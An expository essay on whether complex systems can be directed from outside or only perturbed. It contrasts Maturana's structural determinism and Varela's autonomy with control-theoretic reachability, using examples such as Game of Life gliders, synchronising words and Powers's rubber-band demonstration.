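# Can a complex system be directed from outside, or only perturbed? Structural determinism, autonomy and controllability

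## What is the difference between directing a system and perturbing it?

Structural determinism is the thesis that a system's own structure determines every change it undergoes, so outside events can trigger a change but cannot determine what it will be. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana proposed it in the 1970s, in work on living cells and nervous systems that he did partly with his former student Francisco Varela. Control theory, a branch of mathematics and engineering, studies which conditions someone can bring a system into by acting on it from outside. Many systems can be brought into any condition this way. Writers in both fields use the words "control", "state" and "autonomous", often with different meanings.

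Breeders, doctors, legislators and AI developers all act from outside on a system with its own structure, and all want to bring it to a particular state. How much they can promise and what they need to know beforehand depend on whether they can choose the result or can only prompt changes and see what happens.

### States, inputs and a rule

The philosopher Evan Thompson, in *Autonomy and Emergence*, a chapter of his book *Mind in Life* (2007), describes a dynamic system as a mathematical model with two parts: a description of the system's state at one moment, and a rule that turns this description into a later one. Where an outsider can act on the system, the rule needs a second entry, the input:

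next state = f(present state, input)

The state is what one must know about the system now to work out, given the inputs, what it will do next. An input is a variable that an outside agent can set, and f is the rule. In continuous time, f takes the form of a differential equation, but separate steps are easier to follow.

Take a desk fan with three states and two buttons, Step and Stop.

| Present state | Press Step | Press Stop | Press nothing |
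|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Low | Off | Off |
| Low | High | Off | Low |
| High | Off | Off | High |

This table defines f completely. In the Step column, the same press starts a fan that is off, speeds up a fan that is on low, and turns off a fan that is on high. Someone in the next room who hears the Step button click cannot tell which of the three happened.

Living things show the same dependence on state. Thompson describes a 1985 experiment in which Haken, Kelso and Bunz had people move both index fingers from side to side at the same rate. At slow rates there are two stable patterns, one in which the matching muscles of the two hands contract together and one in which they alternate, so the same rate can occur with either pattern. Past a critical rate, one pattern loses its stability and the fingers switch to the other. Thompson writes that the rate does not "dictate or prescribe" the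 pattern, although changing the rate leads the fingers from one pattern to another.

### Four meanings of "determined from outside"

People who say that something outside "determined" what a system did may mean any of four things.

The weakest is influence, which means that in at least one state, two different inputs lead to two different results. A fan on low goes to high if you press Step and to off if you press Stop, so the buttons influence it. Maturana never denied that outside events influence living systems in this sense.

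To say that an input instructs a system is a far stronger claim. It means that the input alone fixes the outcome, so the outcome would have to be the same for every present state and every f. The fan's Stop button doesn't meet this condition. It leads to off from every state, but only because of how the fan is wired. If an electrician connected the button to the fast setting, the same press would give high. In *Biology of Language*, Maturana (1978) called an interaction instructive if the properties of the outside entity would specify the state that the system adopts, and he held that no such interactions occur.

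Another property is reachability, which means that for every state someone might want, some input or sequence of inputs brings the system there. The outsider picks a goal and then looks for the presses that lead to it, which may depend on the system's current state. The fan takes two Steps to get from off to high, but only one from low. Control theorists call a system controllable if every state is reachable from every other, and they have formal tests for this. The fan is controllable, and nobody even needs to know its current state to get it to high, because Stop, Step, Step always ends there. A small change to the table would make it uncontrollable. If Step at high blew a fuse and no button did anything afterwards, nobody could get the fan back to low by pressing buttons, even though the buttons would still influence it while it worked.

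Rewriting, finally, replaces f itself. An outsider can rewire the fan so that Step leads from off straight to high, which changes the effect of every later press of Step in the off state. What counts as rewriting depends on how someone describes the system. Thompson writes that a system in the world stands out as a single whole "as some observer sees and conceptualizes things". An engineer who counts the wiring as part of the fan's state gets a larger table, in which rewiring is one more input. So people who disagree about whether an outsider redesigned a system or merely steered it may in fact disagree about what belongs in the state.

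Maturana used "perturbation" to mean an outside event that triggers a change in a system without specifying what the change will be. The event need not be slight, as the ordinary sense of the word suggests. He distinguished perturbing interactions from disintegrating ones, which trigger changes that the system does not survive as the kind of thing it was. By this definition, every press that changes what the fan is doing perturbs it, even when the owner wanted exactly that change. Directing a system, in the ordinary sense, means choosing an outcome and bringing it about, which takes reachability or rewriting. The terms differ because perturbing concerns what determines the outcome, while directing concerns whether someone outside can choose it. The dispute is over how far an outsider can choose the outcome when the system's own structure determines how it responds.

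### Structure, organisation and the living cell

Maturana distinguished between a system's organisation and its structure, which everyday speech tends to confuse. Organisation is the set of relations between components that make something a system of its kind. Structure is the actual components and relations in a particular system. A desk fan's organisation requires a motor that turns blades, while its structure includes details such as having four plastic blades, one of them chipped. Two fans can have the same organisation but different structures, and a fan's structure can change for years while it remains a fan. If someone removes the blades, the fan loses its organisation and becomes a different class of object. Maturana concluded that reproducing a system's organisation is enough to explain it, but reproducing a particular system also requires copying its structure.

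His terms do not match the notation exactly. He defined a change of state as a change of structure in which the system keeps its identity. For him, structure therefore includes both the position of the fan's switch, which is state in the table, and the wiring, which is f. Structure also determines what can perturb a system. Ultraviolet light sets off a response in a bee's eye and almost none in a human one, so the list of possible inputs depends on the system as well as its surroundings.

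Maturana coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", for the special kind of organisation that living things have. *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (Whitaker, 2003), an annotated dictionary of the theory, quotes Varela's 1979 definition. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components. Through their interactions, these components keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they make it a distinct unit in space by setting its boundary.

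The cell is the model case. Chemical reactions inside it build and repair the membrane, which holds the reacting molecules together so that the reactions can continue. Thompson notes that if something interrupts this process for long enough, the components no longer form a unit and drift apart into the surrounding fluid. Maturana and Varela called a system allopoietic if its operation produces something other than itself. The fan is allopoietic because it produces moving air.

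Autopoiesis is the best-studied case of a wider property, operational closure. A network of processes has this property when each process depends partly on others in the network and helps to produce others in it. In a cell, breaking down sugar releases energy, the cell uses that energy to make enzymes, and some of those enzymes break down sugar. In 1979 Varela called this property organisational closure. Thompson keeps that term for the circular relations and uses "operational closure" for the activity that runs through them. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) uses a version of the definition that Di Paolo and Thompson revised in 2014.

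A system that is closed in this sense still interacts with its surroundings, although critics have often read closure as isolation. A cell constantly takes in food and gives off heat and waste, and would die if it stopped. Varela and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen were explicit in 1978, in a passage that Whitaker quotes: "by no means do we imply interactional closure". Their claim is that the system itself determines what effects an outside event has on it. When sugar enters a cell, for example, the reactions already running there determine what happens to it.

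A system can have operational closure without being autopoietic. Thompson's example is an insect colony, which has a social and territorial boundary rather than a membrane. Varela wrote that autopoiesis, with its production of components and its physical boundary, was too narrow for animal societies and human institutions, so he chose the broader term "autonomy" for them.

### Three senses of "autonomous"

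Varela uses "autonomy" to mean self-law. A system is autonomous if operational closure makes it the unit that it is. Cells are autonomous in this sense, and so are nervous systems, immune systems, whole organisms and ecosystems, according to Thompson.

Control theorists and mathematicians use "autonomous" in a much weaker sense, for a system with no inputs, so that the formula reduces to next state = f(present state). *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020) uses the word this way when it calls a computing agent and its environment, taken together, "a single autonomous system". If the system is the agent alone, the environment's effects on it are inputs. If the system includes both, the same events are internal, though nothing physical has changed. A model of the solar system that leaves out everything beyond the planets and the sun is autonomous in this sense but not in Varela's,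 because the planets do not sustain one another's existence. A cell in a changing broth is autonomous in Varela's sense, but it receives a steady stream of inputs, so a mathematician would not call it autonomous.

In the engineer's sense, which newspapers also use for cars and drones, a machine is autonomous if it works unattended. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) reports that Froese and Ziemke call this behavioural autonomy and contrast it with the constitutive autonomy of living things. A dishwasher on a timer has only behavioural autonomy. It runs with nobody in the kitchen, but it did not make its own parts, does not maintain itself, and follows a programme that somebody else wrote.

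From here on, "autonomous" without a qualifier has Varela's meaning.

### Varela's contrast between control and autonomy

*Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela's 1979 book, opens by contrasting autonomy with control, which he also called allonomy, or "external law". A table late in the book, reproduced by Whitaker, sorts the vocabulary of systems research under these two headings. It lists input and output, signal flow, state transitions and the black box under control, and identity, stability, resilience and "perturbations – compensations" under autonomy. In a control description, an input leads to an output, whereas in an autonomy description, the system compensates for a disturbance in its own way.

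The contrast has a mild and a strong reading. In the mild one, control and autonomy are two ways of describing the same thing. Varela wrote in the same book that the autopoietic and allopoietic descriptions of a system are complementary and that observers choose between them according to their needs. A brewer can treat yeast as a device that turns sugar into alcohol, and a biologist can treat the same yeast as a population of cells keeping themselves alive. Varela and Goguen included the input–output approach in their own method, as the stage at which investigators fix certain modes of interaction "with a purpose in mind". But Varela denied that such descriptions add up to a description of the whole. An investigator who splits a cell into regulatory mechanisms, each with its inputs and outputs, has still not described what makes it one living thing.

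Thompson leans towards the strong reading, on which autonomous and heteronomous systems are different kinds of system. A heteronomous system, his term for the opposite of an autonomous one, is defined by external control mechanisms and a flow of information from input to output. His examples include traditional computer programs and a typical artificial neural network, where an outside observer assigns the inputs and judges performance against an externally set task. An autonomous system, he writes, "does not have inputs and outputs in the usual sense". Varela (1997) was just as firm, holding that we cannot understand living things at all unless their autonomy is "highlighted instead of forgotten".

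The mild reading is easier to defend, if only because the brewer does succeed in making beer. The strong reading also depends on a view of control that control theorists need not accept. Raginsky (2023), in *Biological Autonomy*, compares the closure tradition with the behavioural approach of the mathematician Jan Willems. Willems treated control as the interconnection of systems, without deciding in advance which variables are inputs and which are outputs. Raginsky argues that this is a better basis for modelling biological autonomy than the older cybernetic scheme. If he is right, a cell's lack of inputs "in the usual sense" does not by itself rule out applying control theory to it.

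## Why did Maturana hold that no system can be instructed from outside?

Maturana derived his case against instruction from an account of what scientists do when they explain something, not from autonomy or an experiment. The case applies to desk fans as much as to cells. Its core takes up barely two pages of *Biology of Language*, where he describes what he calls structure-determined systems and concludes that science can deal only with such systems.

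### The argument of 1978

Maturana spelled out structural determinism in four clauses, which a mousetrap can illustrate. An interaction either perturbs the system, as when a mouse springs the trap, or disintegrates it, as when a boot crushes it. A perturbation only triggers the change; the force of the snap comes from the spring, not the mouse. Structure also determines how the trap breaks, since a boot that splits a wooden trap would shatter a plastic one. Under the last clause, the system's structure specifies what properties an outside entity must have to affect it, which is why a few grams on the plate will spring the trap but shouting will not.

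At any moment, then, a system's organisation and structure determine three sets of possibilities. Maturana called them the domain of states (for the trap, set and sprung), the domain of perturbations (whatever can change the system's state without destroying it) and the domain of disintegration (whatever can destroy it). All three can shift as the structure changes. If the trap rusts, for example, it may take a heavier mouse to spring it.

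Maturana's argument that no outside entity instructs a system, by itself specifying the state the system adopts, runs as follows:

1. To explain something scientifically is to propose a deterministic system that would generate it, compute what that system would do next, and check the prediction against observation.
2. In such a system, the relations and interactions of the components determine every change.
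3. If outside entities could instruct systems, all instructable systems would adopt the same state under the same perturbation.
4. Observers tell two systems apart by the different states these adopt under perturbations that the observers consider identical.
5. Observers therefore could not tell instructable systems apart, and any systems that they can tell apart are not instructable.
6. Science can deal only with structure-determined systems, and these do not undergo instructive interactions.

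A cook who adds vinegar to two unlabelled white powders can tell baking soda from cornflour because only the baking soda fizzes. If the vinegar alone specified the result, both powders would react the same way and the test would be useless. If outside influences always specified the result, every test would be useless, because testing something means interacting with it from outside. *Cognition* (Maturana, 1978) compares a scientist in that position to King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold, because the scientist's instruments would specify the structure of whatever they touched.

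The argument therefore concerns what science can describe, and no measurement on a cell could confirm or refute it. Maturana himself called a system that takes instruction "epistemologically, out of the question". The argument depends heavily on its first premise, Maturana's assumption that every scientific explanation is deterministic. He treated chance as a way to compute what happens in systems that nobody can observe in detail. Readers who think that some events really are random will not accept this, and even those who do may doubt that the conclusion rules out control.

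In *Cognition*, Maturana also concedes a kind of outside influence that matters to anyone who wants to steer a system. He writes that the outside entity "only selects" the structural change that follows the interaction. The system's structure determines which changes are possible and what triggers each one, and the outside event determines which of them occurs.

Scientists and laypeople nevertheless often say that signals instruct cells and that teachers pass on information. Maturana considered such talk "at best, metaphorical", because it does not describe how the systems operate. He thought it was harmful in the study of learning. Saying that an animal acquires a representation of its environment, in his view, explains nothing and wrongly implies that the environment puts something into the animal.

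Varela was more lenient. In a 1979 passage that Whitaker quotes, he discusses the triplets of DNA bases that biologists say "encode" amino acids. A triplet does so only because of a long chain of chemical steps inside the cell, and "code" is shorthand for that chain. Varela accepted the shorthand as useful so long as one can still spell out the steps. This position seems more workable, because it lets a biologist say that a hormone "tells" a cell to divide without supposing that the hormone would have the same effect on any cell.

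### The nervous system and Ross Ashby

Maturana came to the idea through his work on the nervous system. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, trace it to "Biology of Cognition", an internal report he wrote in 1969 at Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the report, Maturana denied that the nervous system works like a digital computer and that behaviour is a response to a stimulus.

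Maturana developed this reasoning in the 1978 papers. He described the nervous system as a closed network because every change of activity among its neurons leads to other changes of activity among them. He considered it closed even though it has eyes at one end and muscles at the other, because muscle movements alter what the senses register, so the loop closes through the environment. An observer standing in the environment sees an input and an output, but one small enough to stand in the gap between two neurons would see the network's input and output there instead.

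Maturana illustrates this with a pilot who lands in thick fog by instruments alone. When friends congratulate him, he is puzzled, because all he did was keep a set of readings in a certain sequence. The flight exists for the people on the ground, while everything that happened inside the plane followed from the structure of the plane and the pilot. Maturana concluded that a nervous system, by its own operation, cannot distinguish a perception from a hallucination, since both are changes in neural activity.

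Varela and Maturana then extended this thinking to the whole living cell. In a text that Whitaker reproduces, Maturana recalled Varela saying that if a "circular organization" was enough to characterise living things, someone ought to be able to state it formally. They began a full verbal description, which became their 1972 essay on autopoiesis.

In 1975 Maturana was still calling his systems "state-determined". A footnote in *Biology of Language* records the change of name. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, used the older term for systems whose present state, under given conditions, determines what they do next. Strix Research, in a modern rewriting of Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, uses "state-determined" to explain his word "absolute".

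The same book describes what Ashby called an ultrastable system. When its main variables reach a critical value, some part of the system switches abruptly, which changes how the system behaves. If the new behaviour leads to another critical value, the system switches again, and this continues until it reaches behaviour that avoids critical values. The environment triggers the switches but does not specify the system's final arrangement.

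Scholars disagree about how much Maturana owed to Ashby. Froese and Stewart (2010), in *Life After Ashby*, count Ashby's work among the foundations of the theory of autopoiesis. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, answer that the two frameworks are incompatible, because Ashby studied changes of state in fixed components, whereas an autopoietic system makes and replaces its components. They acknowledge that the 1972 text cites Ashby and that Maturana mentioned ultrastability in 1970, but point out that he was describing the nervous system, not the organism. They also warn against reading much into shared words, because the vocabulary was not yet settled. In 1972, Maturana and Varela used "structure" for what they later called organisation.

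This reply is strongest about autopoiesis. On the narrower point, the case against instruction, Maturana probably drew on Ashby. That case began with the nervous system, the subject on which Maturana mentioned ultrastability, and its central notion had a name that Ashby had used. However, a shared term and a passing reference do not prove the influence.

### How organisms come to fit their surroundings

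Maturana used structural coupling to explain why organisms suit the places where they live, even though, in his view, their surroundings cannot instruct them. According to Soto-Astorga and Letelier, he considered this concept a greater contribution than autopoiesis.

An observer can imagine many histories for the same organism, each with a different sequence of perturbations. The organism's surroundings supply one of these sequences and so select one history. Many organisms are also plastic, meaning their structure can change while their organisation stays the same, so each encounter may alter how they respond to the next. If the surroundings keep presenting the same conditions, a plastic system either arrives at a structure that lets it continue or disintegrates. An organism that is still alive after a long time therefore fits its surroundings, although nothing outside it specified its structure.

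Maturana gave two examples from the body. Vertebrates have many kinds of cells that can produce antibodies, and a foreign substance triggers some of these to multiply. The resulting immunity suits the substance because the body already had cells that matched it. Similarly, the body first lays down thin layers of bone with no regard to the direction of stress. It constantly renews the layers but reabsorbs more quickly those that bear no load, so the remaining layers follow the lines of stress, as if an engineer had planned them.

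In structural coupling, organisms also change their surroundings. Soto-Astorga and Letelier use oxygen as an example. Early life did without it. About 3.2 billion years ago, by their dating, one line of bacteria began to split water and release oxygen, which was poisonous to its competitors. Other lines that depended on oxygen evolved later. Someone who saw only the end of this history might conclude that animals had adapted to an atmosphere that living things had no part in making.

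On this account, learning is structural coupling within a single lifetime. Maturana allowed that people can set an aim for a learner, but held that the aim gives only "a bias, a direction". The structure the learner acquires depends on their original structure and the whole course of the learning. He added that different physiologies can produce the same behaviour. Two people may learn the same dance from the same teacher through different changes in their nervous systems, and the teacher can get the dance they chose without knowing or choosing any of those changes. Maturana's denial of instruction therefore allows more outside direction than it first appears to, at least of behaviour.

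### A glider in the Game of Life

Researchers can list everything that might happen to a small enough artificial system, which no one can do for a living cell. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) notes that Varela and Maturana were already planning a computer simulation of autopoiesis in 1971, inspired partly by the mathematician John Conway. Randall Beer's *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) used Conway's Game of Life for this purpose, and Beer, a cognitive scientist, has been working out the details since.

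The Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each living or empty, which all change together in steps. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *2D CA Glider Database* gives the rules. An empty cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are living. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are living, and otherwise dies.

A glider is a pattern of five living cells. On an otherwise empty grid, it returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. It alternates between two shapes, which Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, calls the wedge and the rocket. Each shape can face four ways and has a left-handed and a right-handed version, which makes sixteen states. Beer also counts the empty cells that touch the living ones as part of the glider, because they must be empty for the pattern to continue. In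 Maturana's terms, the cycle that keeps regenerating the pattern is the glider's organisation, and its structure is whichever of the sixteen states it is in.

Twenty-four cells surround a glider defined in this way. Since each can be living or empty, there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible surroundings. Beer imposed every one of them on each shape, with the rest of the grid empty, and computed the next step. His counts give this picture:

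| What happens at the next step | Wedge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| The glider continues as if undisturbed | 8,320 | 15,456 |
| The glider survives in a different state from the one it would have reached | 64,120 | 7,040 |
| The glider disintegrates | 16,704,776 | 16,754,720 |

A wedge survives more than three times as many surroundings as a rocket. Only 1,148 surroundings are survivable for both, and these disturb neither shape. Any surroundings that divert one shape therefore destroy the other. For example, 21,112 surroundings turn a wedge to face another way but would destroy a rocket, so someone who knows only the surroundings cannot predict which will happen.

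About 99.4 per cent of the surroundings destroy the glider in either shape, so its shape usually makes no difference to whether it survives. Maturana could answer this apparent objection by saying that destruction depends on structure just as survival does, since these surroundings are fatal only because of the conditions that a glider needs to persist.

Beer also showed why particular surroundings have the effects they do. Some, for example, turn a wedge into a rocket heading back the way it came. For this to happen, one empty cell at the edge of the wedge, which already has three living neighbours, must stay empty. It would come alive with exactly three, so the outside cell next to it must be living to bring the count to four. Another cell has two living neighbours and must also stay empty, so the outside cell next to it must be empty. After working through all such conditions, Beer found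 that seven of the twenty-four outside cells had fixed values, six could together take any of four patterns, and eleven were free. That makes 4 × 2¹¹ = 8,192 surroundings with the same effect. A living cell outside the glider adds one to a count to which the glider also contributes, so its effect can't be stated in advance without knowing the glider's contribution.

An outsider can still steer a glider, even though no single pattern instructs it. Beer found that if an experimenter can reset the surroundings at every step, a sequence of at most four perturbations will take a glider from any of its sixteen states to any other.

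An outsider who can set the surroundings only once can do far less, because the surroundings then change by the same rules as the glider. Of the 72,440 surroundings in which a wedge survives one step, it survives a second step in 4,458 and lasts beyond the tenth in 2,241. From the third step on, the surviving gliders meet only perturbations that leave them undisturbed. Beer treats this narrowing as the simplest form of structural coupling. Larger surroundings allow longer and more varied histories, but there are too many to check one by one.

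Enthusiasts have long known how to make gliders turn, but in every case Beer examined, their devices destroy the glider and build a new one a few steps later. That counts as success for an enthusiast who wants a glider to leave in a certain direction, but Maturana would call it a disintegration because the original glider did not survive.

The glider is limited as evidence for structural determinism because Conway's rules are deterministic, so the model could not have shown anything else. It does make the claim exact and show how much an outsider can still do if the claim is true. Bich and Arnellos hold that autopoiesis is possible only where components transform one another as molecules do, so a glider, whose cells are only living or empty, may not be autopoietic. This doesn't affect the argument about instruction, which needs only a system whose structure determines its changes.

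Beer's later work removes some of the restrictions. For small enough grids, *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) works out how the glider responds to its surroundings and how they respond to it, then combines the two to derive every life a glider can lead there. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) starts from the glider's organisation, which it describes as a network of 352 processes with 5,912 dependencies, and derives the same responses that Beer found in 2014 by trying every case. So the glider's organisation and structure determine what can perturb it and what can destroy it, as Maturana's last clause requires.

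Beer and colleagues then add a second ring of 32 cells around the first. About one in 800 of the roughly 144 quadrillion arrangements with a glider at the centre lets the glider survive the next step. The exact limits still depend partly on how the observer defines disintegration. Beer and colleagues say that a glider has disintegrated if anything interrupts its organisation. If they treated a glider that re-forms immediately as the same glider, some of the deaths would count as survivals.

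## Does the argument rule out control?

Maturana denied that an input can fix an outcome by itself, but someone who wants to control a system needs much less than that. Let s be the present state, g the goal, u an input or a sequence of inputs, and f(s, u) the state in which the system ends up. The difference is then easy to write down:

- An input u instructs if there is one outcome g such that f(s, u) = g for every state s and every rule f.
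- A system with the rule f is controllable if, for every state s and every goal g, there is some u such that f(s, u) = g.

An instructing input would have to work on every system, but a controller can examine the system first and then choose the input. A system may therefore be controllable even if no input instructs. Whether it is controllable depends on its own f, and for many systems this can be checked by calculating the rank of a matrix.

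### A sequence that always ends in the same state

A machine with four states, numbered 0 to 3, shows how close an outsider can come to instructing a system. It has two buttons. Button a moves the machine to the next state, or from 3 back to 0. Button b moves it from 3 to 0 and does nothing in the other states.

| Present state | Press a | Press b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
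| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who can see the state needs at most three presses of a to reach any other. But suppose the display is broken. Computer scientists use the term "synchronising word" for a sequence of inputs that leads to the same state from every starting state, and baaabaaab is one for this machine. The outsider can work out on paper which states remain possible:

| Pressed so far | Possible states |
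|---|---|
| nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| b | 0, 1, 2 |
| baaa | 0, 1, 3 |
| baaab | 0, 1 |
| baaabaaa | 0, 3 |
| baaabaaab | 0 |

Only b shortens the list, because it sends both 0 and 3 to 0. Three presses of a put both 0 and 3 back on the list, so the next b can merge them. No shorter sequence works. After the ninth press the machine is in state 0 wherever it began, and the outsider, who has observed nothing, can then move it to any other state by pressing a.

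This depends on the wiring, as with the desk fan's Stop button, though it looks like instruction. Suppose an electrician rewires b so that it swaps 0 and 3 instead of taking both to 0. The same nine presses now lead from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 0. No sequence synchronises the rewired machine, because neither button ever takes two states to the same one, so all four states remain possible. The machine is still controllable, because anyone who can see its state can press a until it reaches the state they want.

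### What is left of Maturana's thesis

This example is consistent with structural determinism, because the table determines what happens at every press and the button only triggers it. The thesis also limits what the person pressing the buttons can do. They can reach only states that are in the table, and they can't assume that a sequence that worked on one machine will work on another that looks the same.

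Maturana himself left room for this kind of steering in "Ontology of Observing", an essay in the American Society for Cybernetics' conference workbook *Texts in Cybernetic Theory* (1988). He wrote that nobody can predict a system's interactions from its structure alone. If structure does not determine which interactions occur, an outsider may be able to arrange them, for example by applying a synchronising word.

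He also raised the more practical difficulty that a deterministic system need not be predictable. An observer who can't describe the whole system can't compute what it will do. The observer also may not know what state the system is in, and finding out means interacting with its components, which triggers a change that the observer could not have predicted. Maturana concluded that some uncertainty affects every prediction. A synchronising word avoids the problem of the unknown state, because the outsider never has to measure it. But it doesn't help an outsider who can't describe the system, because finding the word requires the table. The table for this machine has four rows, but no biologist has a complete table for a cell.

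### Powers's rubber bands

William Powers, an American engineer who applied control theory to human behaviour, wrote another paper in the American Society for Cybernetics workbook. Like Maturana, he rejected the idea that the environment operates organisms, but his reason was that organisms are themselves control systems. He wrote that control is something such a system does, "not something that is done to it".

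He explained this with the example of a factory worker who has to keep a steam gauge at 327 pounds per square inch. The worker turns a valve one way at 328 and the other way at 326, so he has to remember the right reading. Engineers who wanted to replace him with a machine had to build that reading into it, as a voltage called the reference signal. The machine compares this voltage with one from a pressure sensor, and the difference, called the error, drives a motor that turns the valve.

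Powers learned to repair such systems during the Second World War, when they were used to aim guns. If you push down on the barrel, it seems stuck, because the motor pushes back as hard as you do. But the operator can swing the gun with two fingers on a knob, because the knob changes the reference signal. Powers concluded that whoever can set the reference signal can also set the variable that the system controls. In a person, he proposed, higher levels of the nervous system set the reference signals for lower ones, so an outsider has no equivalent of the knob.

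An outsider can still use what a person is controlling, as Powers showed with a pair of rubber bands. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) describes the set-up. The bands form a figure of eight with a knot in the middle. A demonstrator and a volunteer each put a pen through one loop and hold it against a whiteboard with a dot on it. The demonstrator privately asks the volunteer to keep the knot over the dot, then moves his own pen as he likes. Whenever he pulls one way, the volunteer has to pull the other. The chapter *Do it yourself* notes that the two hands stay equally far from the dot, apart from small errors.

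The model that Willett and colleagues use explains why. Take one dimension, measured from the dot, and let d be the position of the demonstrator's pen, v that of the volunteer's pen and k that of the knot. The bands make k = v + d. The volunteer wants the knot at r and responds to any gap with a strength G, the gain, so that once the hand has settled, v = G(r − k). Putting these together gives:

k = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

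v = G(r − d) / (1 + G)

When the volunteer wants the knot on the dot, r is 0. If G is 100 and the demonstrator moves his pen 10 centimetres to the right, the volunteer's pen ends up 9.9 centimetres to the left, and the knot slips by about a millimetre. The demonstrator therefore directs the volunteer's hand almost completely but has little effect on the knot. By tracing a word upside down, he can get the volunteer to unintentionally write it the right way up.

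Willett and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional version of the model to a 32-second video of the demonstration. The model's pen movements correlated with the volunteer's at 0.98, although the model was set up only to keep the knot in place. The fit was best when the researchers set the target slightly to one side of the dot, which they attributed to the volunteer's viewing angle. So what counted as "over the dot" depended on the volunteer. The fit comes from a single video and a model with six adjustable numbers, so it is good evidence about this performance but weaker evidence about how people behave in general.

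The researchers also found that onlookers rarely work out what the volunteer is doing. None of the 102 people who watched the video at university open days guessed correctly, and some thought the volunteer was drawing. Among 203 people online who had not seen the demonstration before, 13 per cent got it right. Asking people to watch the knot made no clear difference. Five of the 40 who watched the knot guessed correctly, compared with four of the 39 who watched the volunteer's pen. These results matter because directing people by disturbing what they control requires knowing what that is.

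Willett and colleagues go further and call the apparent causal link between environmental triggers and behaviour an illusion. They recommend that public policy help people achieve their own goals instead of looking for the best triggers. Their demonstration doesn't quite support calling the link an illusion. The demonstrator's pull does make the volunteer's hand move, but only because of the volunteer's goal. If the volunteer had agreed to hold the pen still, the same pull would have moved the knot but not the hand.

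Moving the knot against the volunteer's wishes is much harder. If the demonstrator wants it one centimetre to the right of the dot and responds with the same gain of 100, then according to the equations the knot ends up about halfway between the two targets, with the pens about 50 centimetres from the dot on opposite sides. Real bands would probably snap first. It is easier to ask the volunteer to keep the knot somewhere else, which changes r, but this works only if the volunteer agrees. Disturbance alone can direct what people do if the outsider knows their goal, but it does not change the goal.

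### Is control only an observer's description?

Maturana made a broader objection to talk of control in "Ontology of Observing". He held that an observer can treat a system either as a whole with properties of its own or as a set of interacting components, and that the whole cannot act as one of its components. He therefore regarded regulation and control as relations that an observer draws between descriptions of the whole and descriptions of the parts, not as operations among the components. A simple thermostat, for instance, contains a metal strip that bends and a contact that closes, but no further part that "keeps the room at 20 degrees".

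A control theorist can accept all of this. Reachability is a relation between inputs and states, and someone has to describe both. The input sequence baaabaaab still leads to state 0. Maturana also held that determinism depends on the distinctions an observer makes. If dependence on an observer were enough to discredit control, it would discredit structural determinism too.

In the same essay, Maturana compares a living system to a boat adrift without rudder or oars. Wind and waves generate the boat's course from moment to moment, and it is always in the only place it could be. The other courses it might have taken exist only in an observer's imagination. He infers that aims and purposes play no part in how a living system operates.

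A system can be controllable from outside even if nothing could have gone otherwise. Calling it controllable means that if someone supplied a certain input, the system would go to a certain state. Such conditional claims can be true in a completely deterministic world, and people who test machines rely on them constantly. If the boat had a rudder and a helmsman, then on Maturana's account the boat, the water, the wind and the helmsman together would still follow a single course, and in reasonable weather it would end in the harbour the helmsman had in mind.

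### Thermostats and cells

Critics can also point out that structural determinism applies to thermostats as well as cells, so it cannot show that living things are especially hard to control. In the American Society for Cybernetics workbook, Maturana himself applies the thesis to anything an observer can divide into components, whether or not its structure is constantly changing. This includes bricks and also thermostats, which anyone can control by turning a dial.

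Defenders of Maturana may reply that he never meant structural determinism to set life apart, since he had the concept of autopoiesis for that. This is fair, but it means that anyone who thinks outsiders cannot direct a cell or a person as they direct a thermostat must argue from autopoiesis or some other feature of living things. Powers offers one such feature, which is that an organism's reference signals come from within, whereas a thermostat's is set by a dial on the outside. He traced the most basic signals, such as those for blood sugar and body temperature, to DNA, though he admitted that this was for lack of a better idea. Even if he was right, the difference concerns who sets the goals, and outsiders can still exploit goals that the organism already has.

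The dispute over Ashby's influence on Maturana also bears on this question. According to Bich and Arnellos, Froese and Stewart concluded that an autopoietic system, as Maturana first described it, would be stable by default and would change only when disturbed. Their example was a robot that repairs itself when damaged. If organisms were like that, an outsider could direct them fairly easily, because they would not change between inputs.

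Bich and Arnellos answer that a cell is never at rest in this way, because its components keep breaking down even when nothing disturbs it. They also argue that Ashby's machines select from states given in advance, whereas an autopoietic system keeps redefining its own structure and the range of things it can do. They add that an autopoietic system has no command centre, not even the nucleus or brain, and that in principle every component can contribute to its response.

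The lack of a command centre is little obstacle to control, since the four-state machine has none either. A changing structure is a more serious problem, because the definition of controllability takes the list of states and the rule f as given. If a cell alters its own table while the outsider is pressing the buttons, a sequence that worked once may later fail. In principle the outsider can deal with this by counting the alterations as part of the state, as an engineer can include a fan's wiring in its table. The enlarged table stays fixed if the alterations follow a rule, and Maturana's determinism implies that they do, but it is unclear whether anyone could write such a table down. The strongest reason to doubt that outsiders can control living things is therefore how much they would have to know, and structural determinism adds little to that reason. Some goals also don't require the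 full table, since brewers can use yeast without it.

### Control without fixed inputs

Thompson's view that autonomous systems lack inputs and outputs "in the usual sense" suggests a different objection. If a cell has no inputs, it makes no sense to ask which states a sequence of inputs could reach. Jan Willems's account of control as interconnection avoids this difficulty. He described a system by the set of all histories that its laws allow for its variables. Controlling the system means connecting it to a second one so that the two share some variables. If the first system allows the set of histories B₁ and the second allows B₂, only the histories in both sets, B₁ ∩ B₂, can occur once the systems are connected.

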